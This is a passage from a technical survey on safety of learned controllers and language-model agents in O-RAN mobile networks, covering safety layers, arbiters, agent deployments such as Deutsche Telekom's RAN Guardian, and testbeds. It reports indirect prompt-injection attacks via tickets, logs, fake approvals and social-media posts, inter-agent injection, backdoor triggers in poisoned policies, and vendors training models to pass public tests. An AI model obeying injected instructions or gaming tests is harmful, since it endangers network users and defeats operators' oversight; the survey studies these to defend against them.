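where Ĉᵢ is the predicted delay and ωᵢ the limit. Suppose the policy proposes 40% of capacity for video, 20% for voice and 40% for VR, with a predicted VR delay of 13 ms against a limit of 10 ms. A 35/20/45 split and a 25/25/50 split would both meet the limits. The squared distances from the proposal are 50 and 350, so the safety layer selects the first.

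Nagib and colleagues trained the policies with a VR limit of 10 ms, then tested them in simulation with familiar and changed traffic, each under the original limit and a stricter one of 5 ms. An unconstrained policy with the same reward met the long-term limit in none of the four cases. SAC-Lagrangian, a common constrained method, worked well only when the test resembled the training.

Compared with competing methods, SafeSlice reduced average delay by up to 83%, short-term violations by up to 93% and resource use by up to 22%. The unconstrained policy used the fewest resources, so the 22% saving must be relative to SAC-Lagrangian.

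The safety layer depends on the accuracy of its predictions. The typical error was 4.4 ms, almost as large as the stricter limit, and SafeSlice produced more violations when the limit changed. The prediction model can also suffer from distribution shift because, like the policy it supervises, it learns from past data. The published algorithm has no step for an overloaded cell in which no split would meet every limit.

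### xTRUCE: an arbiter for several controllers

SafeSlice checks only one controller, so it cannot resolve conflicts between two. The O-RAN specifications provide for conflict mitigation in the near-real-time RIC but, according to Xia and colleagues, do not prescribe how to decide each case. Their arbiter, xTRUCE, prevents xApps from commanding the base station directly. It was designed for language-model agents but also accepts proposals from ordinary programs and learned controllers.

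1. Each xApp proposes targets, such as a minimum data rate or a maximum power consumption, and marks each as hard or soft. The arbiter discards proposals that are malformed, out of date or outside the xApp's permissions.
2. The arbiter defines the safe set, which contains every action that obeys both the network's physical limits and the operator's fixed rules. No xApp can relax these.
3. Within the safe set, it reduces the shortfalls on hard targets in order of the operator's priorities. It improves a lower-priority target only if this does not harm a higher one.
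4. Among the remaining actions, it selects one that best meets the soft targets without changing the network too abruptly.
5. It sends the action to the base station and tells the xApps which targets they missed, by how much and which limits were responsible.

For priority class ℓ, the third step minimises

V_ℓ = Σᵢ βᵢξᵢ²

where ξᵢ is the shortfall on target i and βᵢ its weight. Squaring spreads unavoidable shortfalls, because missing two equally weighted targets by 1 Mbit/s each gives a total of 2, while missing one by 2 Mbit/s gives 4.

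In the video example, the throughput xApp would request 13 Mbit/s and the energy-saving xApp a maximum of 24 PRBs. If the operator ranked throughput higher, the arbiter would set the allocation to 26 PRBs, keep it there, and report to the energy-saving xApp that its maximum was exceeded by 2 PRBs.

If the calculation misses its deadline, the arbiter uses the best action it has already verified, repeats the previous action if that is still safe, or applies a conservative baseline. Every action it sends therefore belongs to the safe set, whatever the xApps propose.

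That guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- A baseline action that satisfies all the physical limits and operator rules must always exist. The guarantee does not cover a cell so overloaded that it cannot deliver the promised minimum rates.
- The arbiter must know the true state of the network, so its measurements have to be accurate and current.
- The safe set covers only limits that someone has written down and modelled correctly. An unforeseen implicit conflict could still do harm.
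- The model treats interference as constant at its last measured value during each decision, although neighbouring cells can change it.

Xia and colleagues simulated four cells with 20 users and corrupted the xApps' proposals to varying degrees. They compared xTRUCE with a direct method, which carried out each xApp's most demanding request, and a clipping method, which scaled those requests to fit the physical limits. The table gives the share of decisions that broke a limit.

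| Method | Broke a physical limit | Left a protected user below 2 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 85–99% | 30–86% |
| Clipping | 0% | 65–92% |
| xTRUCE | 0% | 0% |

The direct method broke a physical limit in 99% of decisions even when the proposals were not corrupted. But the comparison favours xTRUCE, because neither alternative accounted for the operator's rules. The researchers also excluded simulated networks that could not physically provide the minimum rates.

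The arbiter then ran on one real cell with four 5G devices, where it controlled only PRBs. None of its 540 decisions broke a modelled limit. The calculation took a median of 13.3 ms but overran the 100 ms deadline 58 times, and another 33 calculations finished without a verified result. The arbiter therefore used a fallback in about 17% of decisions. It converted PRBs to data rates using a figure measured once beforehand. If signal quality later dropped, a user could get less than the promised rate even though the allocation had passed the check.

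The arbiter misses its deadline more often in larger networks. In simulation, it finished its calculation in time for every decision with one cell but for only 71% with six, even though it had a full second for each. When it ran out of time, it used fallbacks that stayed within the modelled limits but did less to meet the xApps' targets.

### Telling faults from attacks

Many attacks and ordinary faults have the same visible effects, such as lower throughput, longer queues or an unexpected change in PRBs. The table gives examples, with evidence that could help an operator tell them apart.

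| Observation | Possible fault | Possible attack | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slice suddenly loses most of its PRBs | The policy met unfamiliar traffic | A trigger activated a backdoor | The policy's response to slightly altered copies of the same inputs |
| An allocation keeps alternating | Two xApps have opposing goals | A malicious xApp sends permitted but harmful commands | A record of which xApp sent each command, and why |
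| One cell attracts too many users | An update changed how the cell calculates a KPM | The cell's operator sends false reports | The update history and independent measurements |

Even this evidence may be inconclusive, because a harmful command from a legitimate xApp could result from a programming error or a deliberate choice by its vendor.

In *C-RE-ACT*, Salvat Lozano, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (2026) describe how network staff must send each abnormal measurement to either the maintenance team or the security team, even though existing alarms don't show its cause. Of the 56 risks in the O-RAN Alliance's threat catalogue, 34 involve degraded performance or denial of service. An attacker can get a case sent to maintenance by causing only as much packet loss or delay as ordinary congestion would. The network's recovery mechanisms may also hide the early signs.

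C-RE-ACT is a language-model agent that helps staff investigate such cases. It builds a graph of how the abnormal measurements influence one another, then reports where the problem probably began and which checks to run next. In 280 experiments on a physical testbed, it correctly identified the type of degradation (packet loss or delay) in 90% of cases and its location in 96%.

These figures do not measure how well the system separates attacks from faults, because the researchers caused every incident deliberately and included no ordinary faults. The system leaves staff to decide whether an incident is an attack or a fault. Salvat Lozano and colleagues argue that measurements alone cannot distinguish the two without a list of every harmless condition that resembles an attack, and each new vendor or software release adds more such conditions.

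If the maintenance team mistakes false reports for a change in traffic, it may retrain the controller on them, which can make the damage worse.

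## Language-model agents in network operations

A language-model agent uses a large language model to plan network operations and carry them out with software tools. The learned controllers in earlier sections read a fixed set of measurements and make one kind of decision. An agent can also read text, such as an operator's request, an error log or a manual, and choose among many tools. It can therefore take over work that engineers do now, but anyone who can add text to what it reads may be able to influence the network.

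### What agents do, and how fast

Agents do four kinds of work that an ordinary xApp does not:

- They turn an operator's stated aim into settings. *ORION* (2026), for example, translates plain-language requests into policies for the RICs.
- They diagnose faults by combining measurements, logs and technical documents.
- They write or configure xApps.
- They call tools in different parts of the network. ORION does this through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and software.

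Language models are slow for radio control. *Advanced AI Service Provisioning in O-RAN through LLM Engine Integration* (Hashemi Natanzi, Gajjar and colleagues, 2026) gives a response time of 100 to 500 ms for a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with less than 5 ms for a small classifier. The language model could therefore keep up with only the slower loops on the near-real-time RIC. Mayhoub and colleagues describe multi-agent systems on both RICs and in the operator's management system. An agent that works above the fast loop usually sets a goal or builds an xApp, and its mistake can affect every decision the xApp makes until someone notices.

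### How a language model provisions an xApp

Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues built a system in which a language model prepares an xApp but takes no part in running it. In their demonstration, it worked as follows:

1. The operator typed an aim: "predict congestion and reserve 20% PRBs for edge users."
2. An rApp containing the language model Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a specification of the measurements to collect, how to label them and what kind of model to train.
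3. The rApp collected each phone's PRB allocation and signal quality. It labelled the cell as congested whenever it used more than 80% of its PRBs.
4. A separate program, NeuralSmith, trained several types of classifier and returned the best one that met the time limit.
5. The language model filled in the blanks of a pre-tested xApp template, such as the location of the classifier and the action to take.
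6. The system packaged the xApp and registered it with the near-real-time RIC.

The rApp's steps took 384 ms in total once the language model was loaded, not counting data collection and training. In an earlier version, the language model classified congestion itself. It was too slow, produced different outputs for identical inputs and sometimes reported congestion that did not exist.

The template keeps invented code off the network, but it cannot correct a misunderstood aim. A request to "protect cell-edge users" could refer to congestion, interference or failed handovers, and the agent sometimes misread such requests. The resulting xApp would run correctly but solve the wrong problem. Prompting the operator to clarify the aim made the system more reliable.

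The prototype ran over a simulated radio channel with three simulated phones. Its classifier was 97.7% accurate, compared with 84% for a simple rule that reported congestion when PRB use passed 80%. But signal quality and error rates hardly changed in the simulation, and the main traffic switched on and off in six cycles, which may have made congestion unusually easy to predict. The published measurements cover the classifier and provisioning speed, but not whether service improved for the user at the cell edge.

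*xAppGen* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more freedom. The system writes the whole xApp, including its decision logic, then tests and repairs the code. Using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the system produced most xApps in under 20 minutes for about $7 to $15 each. First drafts of an anomaly detector contained about five bugs on average, and two or three rounds of repair removed most of them.

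The generated xApps ran on a real 5G testbed with commercial phones, but their quality varied. The same system produced versions of an interference detector with accuracies ranging from less than 80% to more than 95%. Li and colleagues checked that xApps could register with the RIC, read KPMs and produce an output. An xApp could pass these checks and still be vulnerable to altered measurements.

### What operators run in late 2026

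Operators are deploying agents to analyse network data, find faults and recommend actions. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes letting agents make and carry out decisions without people as a longer-term ambition. Some projects are still trials. Telefónica Deutschland, for example, has completed a proof of concept in which agents design network slices (Telecompaper, *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing*).

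Deutsche Telekom lets agents act on its live network in Germany. Its RAN Guardian, which uses Google's Gemini models, prepares the network for large public events. One agent searches public directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size. Another compares the expected traffic with the capacity of nearby antennas and monitors the network during the event. A third reallocates resources or changes settings and records the result.

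Deutsche Telekom launched its RAN Guardian agent in November 2025. *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026) reports that the agent triggered more than 100 actions at Christmas markets in its first month. For the 2026 carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites in advance. Only five reached peak load, and the agent adjusted them.

Geelen also reports that the time needed to manage a major event fell from hours to about a minute. The company's launch announcement, also by Geelen, reported a smaller reduction, from roughly an hour to a few minutes. Neither gives the number of wrong actions or the number of actions that staff had to reverse.

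Deutsche Telekom restricts its agents to a finite list of actions it considers safe, according to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025). Each agent logs its actions, and staff review the results and can stop it at any time. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that agents make most decisions themselves, but critical changes still need human approval. It is unclear exactly which changes count as critical, though adjusting capacity for an event evidently does not.

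### Instructions hidden in logs and tickets

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into a document that an agent will read during its normal work. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the data it works with as the same kind of text. A false sentence in a support ticket may be enough, whereas the numerical evasion attacks described earlier need carefully calculated changes to measurements.

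*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for general network operations, though not on a radio access network. Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were each given a task and a document, such as a ticket, log or chat message. The agent then chose one of six simulated tools, including one that changed the network's configuration. Some documents contained obvious instructions to ignore policy, while others contained more plausible claims, for example that a manager had approved an emergency change.

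| Safeguard | Unsafe actions, obvious instructions | Unsafe actions, plausible claims | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 13.5% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% | Not tested |
| Second check by the same model | 5.0% | 15.0% | Not tested |
| Ban on configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
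| Check against the approval record | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last safeguard is an ordinary program that runs after the model has chosen a tool. It allows a configuration change only if a separate record shows a valid approval for that change, on that device, at that time, so a claim of approval in a ticket has no effect. The perfect score is largely a result of this design, because none of the attacks included a valid record. An attacker who could alter the record would get past the check.

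The experiment did not test larger models, which may resist these attacks better. Models of similar size differed widely. With the second check in place, one still took unsafe actions in 29% of attacks, while another took none.

Outsiders might be able to influence RAN Guardian through the social media it uses. Someone could post a fake event to draw capacity to the wrong place, or hide instructions in the post. Deutsche Telekom says the agent verifies what it finds, and the finite list of actions would limit the damage. No public test shows how well this verification works.

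### Wrong but plausible diagnoses

An agent can also misdiagnose a fault without any attack. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 5G fault data in which each case had one of eight possible causes. Three general-purpose models with no extra training identified the correct cause in 2%, 5% and 13% of cases. Random guessing would be correct in 12.5% of cases, so the two smaller models may often have failed to give a usable answer.

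The researchers then trained the smallest model to rule out causes in a fixed order. In one case, download speed fell to 421 Mbit/s on a road where it should have stayed above 600. The car was driving below 40 km/h, the phone had enough PRBs, it had changed cells only once, and it was close to the base station. These facts ruled out four causes, and the correct answer was an antenna that pointed too steeply downwards.

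This training raised accuracy to 94%, but the same method reached only 65% on a second dataset. The researchers generated the training explanations automatically from the correct answers and fixed templates, so the model learned to write a tidy explanation for any diagnosis, including a wrong one. An engineer therefore could not judge a diagnosis by how convincing its explanation sounded.

These results probably understate what current agents can do, because Zhou and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized open models.

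### Errors passed between agents

When one agent reports a conclusion to another, the message can be authentic but wrong. *Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with five xApps in one cell, each running a 1-billion-parameter telecom language model. In the scenario, an outage causes a huge number of devices to reconnect at once. The connection requests crowd out ordinary data, so PRB use drops and the overloaded cell looks idle. If an energy-saving agent then switches off part of the cell's capacity, the overload becomes an outage.

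Four of the five agents made this mistake. Only the agent that monitored connection requests, and had previously been trained on such events, recognised the overload. The researchers measured how often one of the other four, a traffic-balancing agent, reached the right decision. It never did when it ignored the other agents' messages, and did only 5% of the time when it used them without a way to judge their reliability. Rejecting the report that differed most from the rest would have made things worse, because that report was the correct one.

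Their solution gives each sender j a trust score from receiver i:

γᵢⱼ = Sⱼ / (Nᵢⱼ + ε)

Here S is the sender's stated confidence, N is the distance between its report and what the receiver would expect from an agent with the same measurements, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With this score, the receiver made the right decision every time.

The correct agent scored high mainly because of its confidence, with an S of 40 against about 3 for the mistaken agents. Its report was further from the receiver's expectation than the reports of two of the mistaken agents. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the method would work against an agent that is confidently wrong.

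The result also matters for systems in which agents check each other's work. MINDR, Deutsche Telekom's planned successor to RAN Guardian, will cover the whole network. The company's *DT MWC2026 Factsheet MINDR* (2026) explains that several agents jointly assess each possible cause of a fault to reduce false alarms. Joint assessment helps if the agents have different information or training, but agents that share a weakness can agree on the wrong cause.

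An attacker could also use one agent to pass malicious instructions to another. The experiments on this come from outside telecoms. Such attacks succeeded 31% of the time in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026). *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which 82.4% of models obeyed malicious instructions from another agent, while 41.2% obeyed them when they came directly. According to the survey, this is because safety training teaches models to resist harmful requests from people but not from other agents.

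### Tool permissions that are too wide

A false instruction or a wrong diagnosis does more damage if the agent can change the network. Like an xApp, an agent can have wider permissions than its task needs, such as a diagnostic agent whose tools also let it change settings. ORION's interface rejects malformed requests and restricts access to controllers, but a well-formed request to switch off the wrong cell could still get through if the agent had permission to make it.

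*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* proposes giving each application only the permissions it needs for its task, such as controlling which phones may join a cell. Operators would have to update these permissions regularly, because changes to the O-RAN specifications can leave an old permission broader than intended.

No published experiment on telecom agents seems to measure how much harm excess permissions cause. The closest evidence comes from NetInjectBench, where banning configuration changes stopped most attacks but also blocked all legitimate changes. Checking each change separately avoided this problem.

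### Should agents act or only advise?

Operators want agents to act mainly because agents are fast, but they also hope for fewer manual errors. Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues note that creating an xApp by hand involves four kinds of specialist, and each handoff adds delay and a risk of mistakes. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of error rates between agents and engineers on a live network.

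Some designs restrict the agent to advice. In *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation* (2026), the agent interprets events and prepares changes but cannot carry them out. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark for general network configuration, assumes that few operators would let an agent configure a live network directly. Even *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026), which argues for giving agents a central role, considers them too vulnerable for real deployment until researchers can prove limits on their behaviour.

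Deutsche Telekom's experience suggests that approval would often be practical. A hundred actions in a month is about three a day, which staff could review individually. Organisers announce most large events well in advance, so staff could also approve many changes before the crowd arrives. Waiting for approval matters more in a sudden surge, when users may lose service in the meantime.

Human approval can also fail, because a busy engineer may accept a convincing but wrong diagnosis. The evidence best supports basing the need for approval on the type of action. An agent can reasonably make small, reversible changes from a fixed list without asking, if a separate program enforces the list. Larger changes should require approval that the agent cannot grant or forge.

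## Testbeds, emulators and digital twins for adversarial conditions

Researchers use recorded data, simulators, emulators and radio laboratories in place of a live network to test how controllers fail. Each leaves out some part of the live network, which limits what testers can conclude.

### Why stress tests need a substitute

A successful attack on a live network would slow down or cut off paying customers, which is why Lacava and colleagues say they could not test their poisoned xApp on one. Jamming tests may also be illegal, because laws often prohibit deliberate interference with authorised radio systems, as Polese, Bonati and colleagues (2024) note in *Colosseum*. Even where a test is possible, an attack's effect is hard to isolate on a live network because traffic and radio conditions never repeat exactly. If throughput fell during a test, the cause could be the attack or heavier traffic.

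A complete substitute would reproduce five things:

- The radio channel, which weakens, reflects and mixes signals on their way to the receiver.
- The protocol software, including the scheduler and the rules for resending lost data.
- The traffic, with its bursts and quiet periods.
- The timing of the RIC, from the measurement to the moment a command takes effect.
- The controller's own effect on the network, so that a bad decision changes the next measurements.

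The table compares the main options. Emulators have two rows because Colosseum emulates the radio channel, while Keysight's RICTest emulates whole cells.

| Environment | What is real | What is modelled or missing | Scale of published examples | Repeatability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dataset | Measurements from an earlier run | Any response to new actions | 7 base stations, 42 users | Exact | Storage and training time |
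| Software simulation | The controller, sometimes the RIC | Radio, protocols and traffic | Up to 32 cells or 64 users | Exact with the same random seed | Computing time |
| Cell emulator (RICTest) | The controller, RIC and interface messages | Base stations, phones and radio | Hundreds of cells | High | A specialised test product |
| Channel emulator (Colosseum) | Radios, protocol software and RIC | The path between radios, and traffic | 128 radio nodes | Same channel and traffic in each run | A large shared facility |
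| Over-the-air laboratory | Radios, protocol software and the path between them | Usually traffic | From one phone to a few dozen radios | Lower, because surroundings change | Equipment, space and permission to transmit |

Simulation is the most flexible option, but it can be slow. In *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026), simulating eight seconds of a network with four cells and six users took about 123 seconds. The measured running time grew in proportion to cells^1.19 × users^0.95, so doubling both made the simulation about 4.4 times slower. A slow simulator can still give correct throughput results, but it is less suited to testing deadlines because simulated time can stop while the controller calculates. A controller that needs two seconds would then appear to meet a one-second limit unless the tester added the delay.

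RICTest emulates the entire network below the RIC. It produces the reports that hundreds of cells would send, accepts commands over the standard interfaces and updates its modelled cells accordingly. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* used it for the attack on the power-saving rApp. The emulated network had ten users in each of the three coverage cells, while the number in the capacity cells varied between 0 and 55. An experiment this large would be hard to run with real phones. But RICTest models the radio too, so a tester can represent a jammer only by changing the modelled figures.

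Gajjar and colleagues built an over-the-air laboratory for their interference xApp, with one base station, one user device and one jammer on a channel of only 25 PRBs. The jammer's signal physically collided with the user's, but the RIC and the base station communicated through a simplified version of E2, so the experiment could not expose weaknesses in the standard interface. Arena, a larger laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston, connects 24 programmable radios to a grid of 64 indoor antennas.

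### Colosseum and OpenRAN Gym

Several of the experiments described in earlier sections used Colosseum, a radio emulator. According to *Driving Innovation in 6G Wireless Technologies* (2024), it is publicly accessible, hosted at Northeastern University, and the largest emulator of its kind that uses real radios.

It has 128 nodes, each consisting of a server and a programmable radio. A node can act as a base station or a phone, depending on the software that the user loads. The radios do not transmit through the air. They feed their signals into a channel emulator, in which another 128 radios and 64 programmable chips alter each signal as if it had crossed a city street or an office. If x(t) is the transmitted signal, the receiver gets

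y(t) = Σₖ hₖ(t) · x(t − τₖ), with at most four terms

Each term represents one path from transmitter to receiver, such as the direct line or a reflection from a building. The coefficient hₖ gives the path's strength and phase, and τₖ gives its delay. A reflection that travels 300 m further than the direct signal arrives 1 µs later. The emulator can update the paths every millisecond, and it adds together the signals from all transmitters that a receiver would pick up, including a jammer's.

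Polese and colleagues describe how they turn a real place into a scenario:

1. They take a three-dimensional model of the place, for example from an online map.
2. They set the positions and movements of base stations and users.
3. A ray-tracing program calculates the paths between every pair of radios for each millisecond.
4. They reduce the result to the four paths the emulator can handle and install it.
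5. They send a known signal through the emulator and compare the output with the calculation. This check is accurate to 20 ns in delay and 0.5 dB in strength.

As of 2024, the Colosseum team calculated every scenario in advance and replayed it. This makes experiments repeatable, so a tester can run a clean xApp and a poisoned one against the same channel and traffic. It also fixes where users go and how signals travel. The emulated network will respond if an xApp changes the PRBs, but a precomputed scenario would not show how changing an antenna's tilt should alter the signal paths. The team planned an upgrade that would calculate channels during the experiment. Colosseum is also a poor match for base stations with large antenna arrays because of its limit of four paths and its standard two antennas per radio.

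OpenRAN Gym is the open-source software that turns these radios into an O-RAN. One part, SCOPE, adds data collection and an E2 connection to open-source base station programs. Another, ColO-RAN, provides tools for building and training xApps and a simplified version of the O-RAN SC's near-real-time RIC. Users can move the software to other laboratories with few changes. They do have to adjust a timing setting, because the emulator's hardware delays the signals.

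### What the Col-O-RAN dataset contains

Polese's group recorded the Col-O-RAN dataset on Colosseum, and Lacava and colleagues trained their poisoned policies on it. The dataset covers 73 hours with seven base stations and 42 users, each within 50 metres of their base station. Each base station divided its 50 physical resource blocks among three slices.

| Slice | Traffic per user | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
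| Video | 4 Mbit/s | Constant |
| Sensors | 30 kbit/s | Random arrivals |
| Low-latency | 10 kbit/s | Random arrivals |

Every 250 ms, the base stations recorded metrics for each user, including throughput, queued data, signal quality, errors, and PRBs requested and granted. The group repeated the runs with different slice sizes and three scheduling methods. After Lacava and colleagues removed malformed entries, 35.5 million records remained.

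The dataset has become a common basis for O-RAN research, which makes results easier to compare but also means that many controllers share its gaps. Video users in the dataset always request 4 Mbit/s, whereas real video traffic comes in bursts. No user is far from the base station, so the records probably contain few of the weak signals found at the edge of a large cell.

### Why a replay cannot show the effect of a wrong action

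Stored data does not show how the network would have responded to different actions, which limits testing as well as training. Suppose a record shows a video slice with 30 PRBs, a demand of 12 Mbit/s and no queue. A tester feeds this record to a poisoned xApp, which cuts the slice to 3 PRBs. The next record still shows the result of allocating 30 PRBs. At 0.5 Mbit/s per PRB, as in the earlier slicing example, a network would carry only 1.5 Mbit/s after the cut, and the rest would collect in a queue.

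| Time after the cut | Queue in the replay | Queue on a network, if demand stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | 0 | 2.6 Mbit |
| 500 ms | 0 | 5.3 Mbit |
| 1 s | 0 | 10.5 Mbit |

The replay hides both the harm and any recovery. A policy that made one mistake might return the PRBs after observing the long queue, but that queue never appears in the replay.

Even the right-hand column depends on an assumption about the traffic. In Lacava and colleagues' live run, the queue shrank after the attack because TCP slowed the sender. A tester with only the dataset and a simple queue formula would have predicted a longer queue. The emulator reproduced this effect because it ran the real protocol software.

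Replay is still useful for questions that do not depend on the network's response, such as how often a classifier mislabels altered inputs or how often a trigger makes a policy choose the attacker's action. Lacava and colleagues measured the attack success rate on the dataset and the loss of throughput on Colosseum.

### Where testers introduce adverse conditions

| Point | What the tester does | What this can represent | What it cannot represent |
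|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Transmits interference, over the air or through a channel emulator | Lost data and its effect on all related measurements | An attacker who changes one figure and leaves the radio signal alone |
| Cell reports | Changes the base station software or the emulated figures | A misreporting cell, or a vendor that calculates a KPM differently | In an emulator without radios, physical evidence that contradicts the report |
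| E2 link | Alters, delays or drops messages | False measurements, changed commands and late reports | Whether an attacker could get past the operator's encryption |
| Shared data layer | Runs an xApp that writes false entries | One application misleading others | Whether that xApp would have passed the operator's checks |
| Training data | Changes records or rewards before training | Poisoning and backdoors | Harm to users, until the model controls a network |
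| RIC platform | Starts many applications or sends reports from many cells | Missed deadlines and overload | The limits of an operator's own hardware |

A jammer produces a consistent set of symptoms. Signal quality drops, errors rise, the base station switches to a slower setting and queues grow. A tester who edits the data directly has to reproduce this consistency by hand. In the Col-O-RAN data, for example, the amount of waiting data closely follows the number of transmissions to a user. Changing one without the other creates a contradiction that a detector could easily find, so the detector might look better in the test than it would against a careful attacker.

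At the shared data layer, the result also depends on where the tester makes the change. Lacava and colleagues distinguish between measurements that an xApp alters before storing them and measurements that are altered when a particular xApp retrieves them. In the first case, every application that reads the entry gets the same false figure, so comparing their inputs would not reveal the change. In the second, other applications may still get the true figure.

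Platform load is easy to overlook because most laboratory networks are nearly idle. In *xDevSM*, base stations took an average of 4.5 or 7 ms to acknowledge a command, depending on their software. These figures come from a network with a single user, so they are little help in predicting the delay when a RIC serves hundreds of cells while another application floods it with requests. An emulator such as RICTest could emulate the cells, but the measured delay would still depend on the computers that run the RIC.

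### The same xApp on different base stations

A controller can pass a test with one vendor's base station and behave differently with another's. xDevSM lets developers run the same xApp on two open-source base station programs, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN. In one experiment, whenever a slice's throughput exceeded a threshold, an xApp lowered the slice's maximum share of physical resource blocks by 5 percentage points.

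Throughput fell below the threshold at a 35% share on OpenAirInterface and at 40% on srsRAN, although both programs used the same number of PRBs and the same radio hardware. The researchers attribute the difference to how the programs schedule users and how finely they report measurements. This xApp followed a simple rule and corrected itself step by step. A learned policy that had memorised 40% as sufficient on OpenAirInterface would have missed the target on srsRAN.

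A more serious problem is that base stations may confirm commands they do not carry out. According to *xDevSM*, OpenAirInterface accepts and acknowledges one kind of request to change the settings of a user's data connection, but its scheduler does not yet apply the change. Zhang and colleagues found a similar fault on their testbed, and also found that the same byte of an acknowledgement has different meanings in two versions of the E2 protocol.

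These faults could make a stress test misleading. Suppose an attack causes an xApp to send a harmful command, the base station confirms the command but ignores it, and service stays normal. The tester might wrongly conclude that the network tolerates the command. A safety command, such as one that restores a slice's capacity, could fail in the same way. To rule this out, testers need to measure what the scheduler did, for example by counting the PRBs each slice received.

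xDevSM includes an automated test that installs a new version of the base station software, connects it to real phones or modems over the air and runs a set of xApps. It records the performance of the cell and its users together with the messages on E2, so a developer can compare the commands with their effects.

### How closely a digital twin matches its network

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular network, but the term covers quite different systems. Colosseum's developers call it a digital twin because it can recreate a real site. A twin can also be a simulator that adjusts itself to measurements from a running network. *ONDT* (2026) presents a modular twin for controlled experiments with xApps and rApps.

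Colosseum's results are close to those of over-the-air tests, at least for jamming. In real transmissions on a 20 MHz channel, a jamming signal about 156 kHz wide reduced throughput by 37–43%, and a 10 MHz signal reduced it by 94–96%. Polese and colleagues report similar trends in the emulator. In a separate experiment with a commercial jammer, Colosseum reproduced the patterns of throughput, signal quality and connection status with an accuracy of 98% in the best case.

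xApps trained in the Colosseum emulator have also been moved to real radios on Arena, where they needed a few rounds of further training to adapt. This is encouraging for development, but it also means the two environments differed enough to affect the policy. A test on Colosseum alone would have examined a slightly different policy from the one that finally ran on Arena.

OpenTwin is an attempt to measure and control this gap continuously. It works as follows:

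1. A trained model reads the network's KPMs and estimates simulator settings that would reproduce them.
2. The simulator runs with these settings, and the system checks its output against the real KPMs.
3. A correction step adjusts the simulator's output as each new report arrives.
4. A detector watches the remaining difference and rebuilds the twin when the difference has grown too large.
5. A fast prediction model, which needs only microseconds, estimates the KPMs that a proposed xApp action would cause. The system allows the action only if the whole range of likely outcomes is safe.

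With the estimated settings alone, the median error in the KPMs was between 14.4% and 34.9%, depending on the size of the network. The correction step reduced it to between 2.7% and 6.5%, about the same as the difference between two simulations that differed only in their random numbers. These tests used simulated radio channels. Zhang and colleagues also used real radios at POWDER, a testbed at the University of Utah, where cables and adjustable attenuators connected a base station to a commercial 5G modem. They report single-digit percentage errors across their simulations and testbeds.

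A twin can reproduce the KPMs with little error and still have the wrong settings. As Zhang and colleagues improved the match, only about four of eleven numerical settings moved towards their true values, and the others moved away. Twins with different settings can produce the same measurements under ordinary conditions but respond differently to an unusual action. This matters especially for stress tests, which deliberately create unusual conditions.

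OpenTwin therefore relies on its record of past prediction errors. It surrounds each prediction with a margin q and updates the margin after every action:

new q = q + γ(e − α)

Here e is 1 if the actual outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the share of misses the operator will accept, and γ sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.1, a miss widens the margin by 0.9γ and a correct prediction narrows it by 0.1γ, so the adjustments cancel out when one outcome in ten is a miss.

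The margins contained the actual outcome 84% of the time in tests with changing conditions and 85% with bursty traffic, below the 90% target. Zhang and colleagues explain that the runs, at 27 to 35 decisions, were too short for the margins to widen enough. The system still approved few unsafe actions, because it had refused most of the actions whose outcomes it predicted badly. But the shortfall shows that a twin can be least reliable just after conditions change, when an operator would most want to use it.

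A malicious cell or application could make this worse by falsifying the KPMs that the twin learns from, because the correction step would gradually fit the twin to the false figures. Zhang and colleagues designed their guarantees for drifting conditions and assumed that the system observes the true result of each action.

### What open test centres check

Northeastern University runs one of the open testing and integration centres that the O-RAN Alliance recognises, and its equipment includes Colosseum. Polese and colleagues describe three main kinds of test at these centres, which check whether a product's interface follows the specifications, whether two products work together, and whether a complete network works from end to end.

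This work has made O-RAN easier to assemble. Mark Reudink of Battelle, a US research organisation, says that integrating an active antenna unit now takes weeks instead of months, and he credits more mature vendor software and test platforms (Tomás, 2026, *Open RAN’s AI era puts interoperability and testing in focus*).

Compatibility tests provide little evidence about the quality of a learned controller's decisions. A poisoned xApp can use every interface correctly, and two products can exchange valid messages while the model makes poor decisions. Polese and colleagues described testing AI as an open problem in 2024, partly because a model may behave differently as conditions and network load change. They suggest that centres could run xApps and rApps through a shared set of reference scenarios, require a minimum score, and estimate how likely a model is to misbehave under unknown conditions.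 Centres would have to keep some of the scenarios secret, because vendors could train their models to pass public ones.

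## Designing stress tests and interpreting the results

A stress test exposes a controller to harmful conditions and measures the effect on users. Conformance testing checks only that a product follows the specifications. For the near-real-time RIC, this means checking functions such as creating and deleting policies and reporting their status, according to *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Testing and Automation* (2026).

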